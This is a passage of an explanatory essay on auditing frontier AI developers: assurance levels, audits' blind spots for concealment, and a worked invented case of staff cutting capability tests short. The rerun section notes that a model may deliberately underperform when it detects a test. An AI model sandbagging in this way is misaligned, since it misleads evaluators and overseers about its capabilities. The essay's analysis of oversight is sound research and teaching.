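They call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

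The wording of a clean report should change with the level. An auditor at AAL-1 might write that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like the accountants' phrase "nothing came to our attention", this describes her search. At AAL-2, she might report on what the company did, writing that she repeated its own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure for one particular model.

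### What AAL-2 takes for granted

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors interview staff across the company to learn how people make decisions in practice. It is also much better than an ordinary audit based on interviews and documents, because the auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use.

But they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. The second assumption was false in many earlier failures of safety auditing. A small group of staff misled the inspectors at Whorlton Hall, and FirstEnergy's letters about Davis-Besse contained false statements. Neither deception required everyone in the organisation to take part, and one team that falsifies its own records can be enough, whether or not its managers know.

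Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have a serious problem, and that staff at half of these are hiding it. Suppose also that an AAL-2 audit finds 80% of the problems that nobody is hiding and 10% of the hidden ones. Auditing all 1,000 companies would find 90 problems and miss 110. Of the 910 companies with clean reports, 12% would have a serious problem, compared with 20% of all companies before the audit. Staff would be hiding the problem at 90 of the 110 companies where the audit missed it. A clean AAL-2 report therefore gives much more reassurance about carelessness than about dishonesty.

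A company can't use a clean AAL-2 report to refute an employee who says that managers hid something from the auditors, because the report is based on the assumption that they didn't.

Brundage and colleagues first explicitly include a review of safety culture at AAL-3, which is not yet feasible. At lower levels, they expect interviews to provide clues, such as several people mentioning that a team cuts corners, and they treat these clues as reasons to look for a technical problem. This is a sensible use of interviews, but it means a company could pass at AAL-2 without anyone having formally assessed how its staff treat risk.

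### How convincing is the proposal?

The main strength of the four levels is that auditors who use them must state what they have not checked. A reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor largely took the company's word. Without such labels, a three-week test and a year's investigation can both appear in a press release as an "independent audit".

The main weakness is that nobody has measured how much each level finds, so the last two columns of the table are reasoned predictions. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the readings, which showed that 29% of audits were false. AI auditing has no comparable figure.

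A theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that whoever commissions an audit could estimate its detection probability by secretly changing something and seeing whether the auditor reports it. An AI company's board could, for example, remove the approval from ten harmless internal releases without telling the evaluators. If the evaluators noticed six, their estimated probability of detecting faults of that kind would be about 60%, though with only ten faults the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The test would require few resources and provide a measurement where there is now only a guess. It would reveal little about faults that people actively conceal, since nobody would be lying to protect the planted ones.

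Audits can also be too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies release major models about every 110 days, so an audit that takes four months could describe a model that the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically when the company makes an important change, but they acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on which changes are important.

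Gomez and colleagues expect the results of model tests to go out of date fastest, and findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, to go out of date slowest. This favours using interviews and documents to study decision-making, where they are fairly strong anyway, and repeated tests to study what a model can do.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors' fees not to depend on their findings, but they recognise that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for another contract. The money would have to come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3. The evidence from Gujarat suggests introducing this rule much earlier. An auditor at AAL-1 relies most on what the company tells her, so she has the most room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

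Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it, so its recommendation to audit more deserves careful scrutiny. Their affiliations give little reason to doubt its account of what the lower levels can miss, since that account would not help sell AAL-1 audits.

### An invented case: tests cut short

An AI developer plans to test whether its new model can break into computer systems, using 400 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each and up to eight hours per attempt. The company reports that 3% of attempts succeeded, and releases the model. An engineer then tells an auditor that his team stopped every attempt after one hour because managers wanted the model released by Thursday.

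He is describing something that would leave traces. Suppose each attempt occupies one processor for as long as it lasts. Almost all the attempts failed, so in a full test they would have used nearly the whole eight hours:

| Trace | If the team ran the full tests | If the team stopped after an hour | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run times | Failed attempts last eight hours | Failed attempts end at one hour | The testing team |
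| Computing records | About 31,000 processor-hours | About 4,000 processor-hours | The team that runs the computers, unless an outside firm keeps the records |
| Release approval | Signed after the last attempt, with the planned limit | Signed on time, with the shorter limit or no mention of one | The managers who signed |
| Messages | Discussion of results | Discussion of the time limit and the release date | Anyone who deleted their own |

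The computing records are the most useful of these because people rarely think of them as evidence about safety, and because the numbers would be very different under the two explanations. The gas supplier's sales figures were useful at the chemical plant for the same reasons. If the approval openly mentions the shorter limit, the engineer is right about the tests, but the managers who signed knew about the change and may have had a reason for it.

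The auditor should secure the records before the people involved know what she is looking for, and then talk to those who know most before those with most to lose:

1. She speaks to the engineer outside the company, and asks which tests he saw, who else was there, and what would prove him wrong.
2. She requests the test logs and computing records for the last three releases, so that the request doesn't point to him or to this model.
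3. She interviews the people who run the computers. They can explain what the records mean, and probably don't know why it matters.
4. She interviews the members of the testing team separately on the same day. She asks each to describe how a typical attempt ends before she mentions any time limit.
5. She asks the manager who approved the release what he understood about the tests when he signed.
6. She shows the company what she has found and asks for its explanation.

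The auditor should also ask people outside the company. If the company rents its computers, the firm that owns them can confirm how many hours the company used that week, provided the company agrees and the answer goes straight to the auditor. Outside evaluators who tested the model before its release can tell her which version they received and when. A former member of the testing team may remember how long attempts usually ran. If the company owns its computers, she loses the best of these sources and has to rely more on the rerun.

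For the rerun, she needs the version of the model that the company tested, with the same tools and instructions. She could take 100 of the 400 tasks at random and let the model try each once with a one-hour limit and once with an eight-hour limit. If the longer limit makes no difference, she should see about three successes with each. If it raises the success rate to 12%, she should see about twelve with the longer limit, and chance would produce three or fewer only about once in 700 such reruns. Unlike a factory, a model may deliberately perform badly when it detects a test. A low success rate is therefore weaker evidence of what the model can do than a high one, unless the auditor can also look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

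Suppose the engineer's claim has a 53% probability before she checks anything, as in the earlier example of the pressure alarm. Three patterns of results would then justify different conclusions:

| What she finds | Probability that the team cut the tests short | What she can write |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm confirms about 4,000 hours, and the model succeeds far more often with the longer limit | 99% | The company stopped the tests early, and its published result understated what the model can do |
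| An outside firm confirms about 31,000 hours, and the longer limit gives about 3% again | 6% | The evidence contradicts the claim for this release |
| The logs disappeared before their normal deletion date, and nobody outside has a copy | 87% | The company could not show that it carried out its test plan |

The probabilities depend on her assumptions about the records. In the first pattern, she judges a total of 4,000 hours to be 90 times as likely if the team cut the tests short as if it didn't. In the second, she judges the high total to be 18 times as likely if the team didn't cut them short. That ratio would be higher if she could rule out that another project used the same account and made up the difference. In the third, she thinks the logs are six times as likely to be missing if they would have been embarrassing as if they wouldn't. If the company routinely deleted all its logs after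 a month, the probability would stay at 53%.

Even at 87%, she should not write that the company cut the tests short, because she would be wrong about one time in eight. But if a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do. A company that promised to run certain tests can fairly be expected to keep proof of them.

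The records may also show one-hour attempts while the longer rerun again gives 3%. In that case, the engineer told the truth and the company's published figure was about right.

### Where judgement remains

In the first pattern, the auditor has proved that a team stopped its tests early and that this affected the result, but not that the company puts speed ahead of safety. The team may have misread the plan, or one manager may have ignored a rule that everyone else follows.

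An auditor can learn more about a developer's safety culture by looking at earlier releases. Suppose testing ran late for five of the last eight models, and the company postponed two of those releases and shortened the tests for the other three. Another auditor with the same records would get the same numbers, but whether they show a poor safety culture is a judgement. The two postponements show that tests can sometimes stop a release, and the three shortened tests may all have been for minor updates. Readers could disagree about whether this record is alarming or about normal, since nobody has published the same figures for other developers.

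An auditor's judgement will be easier to defend if she sets her standard before she sees the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their methods and criteria for success in advance, as many scientists do. She might write that she will call the developer's culture poor if managers shortened dangerous-capability tests for a major release more than once without recording a reason. People could still disagree with the standard, but they would know she hadn't chosen it to fit the result.

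Interviews would help the auditor find out what people expected to happen if they objected. If six members of the testing team independently say they assumed the date was fixed, that is good evidence of what they believed, even if a manager insists that he would have listened. She should report both, the first as a finding about the staff and the second as the manager's representation.

### What the rules ask for

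The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have agreed to follow, asks for less than any of this. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from their most capable models. They must document this and report the results to their board or an equivalent body.

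The code doesn't place duties directly on an outside auditor, and it leaves the company to decide who does the work, which could be its own internal audit department, an outside firm or a mixture. An internal auditor reports to the board and, in principle, can see everything, so she avoids many of the disputes over access that outside evaluators have. But the company employs her, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider such departments independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists for some of the work.

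A duty to assess risk management also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine safety culture. An internal auditor could assess the company's processes by confirming that it has a risk committee, that the committee meets, and that someone signs each release. She would have to ask for the release dates to learn whether the committee has ever changed one.

Evaluators have also begun to write standards for themselves. One of these, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. This goes further than the old system in Gujarat, but it still lets a company choose its evaluator. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers extended beyond particular models and security controls to how the companies govern themselves.
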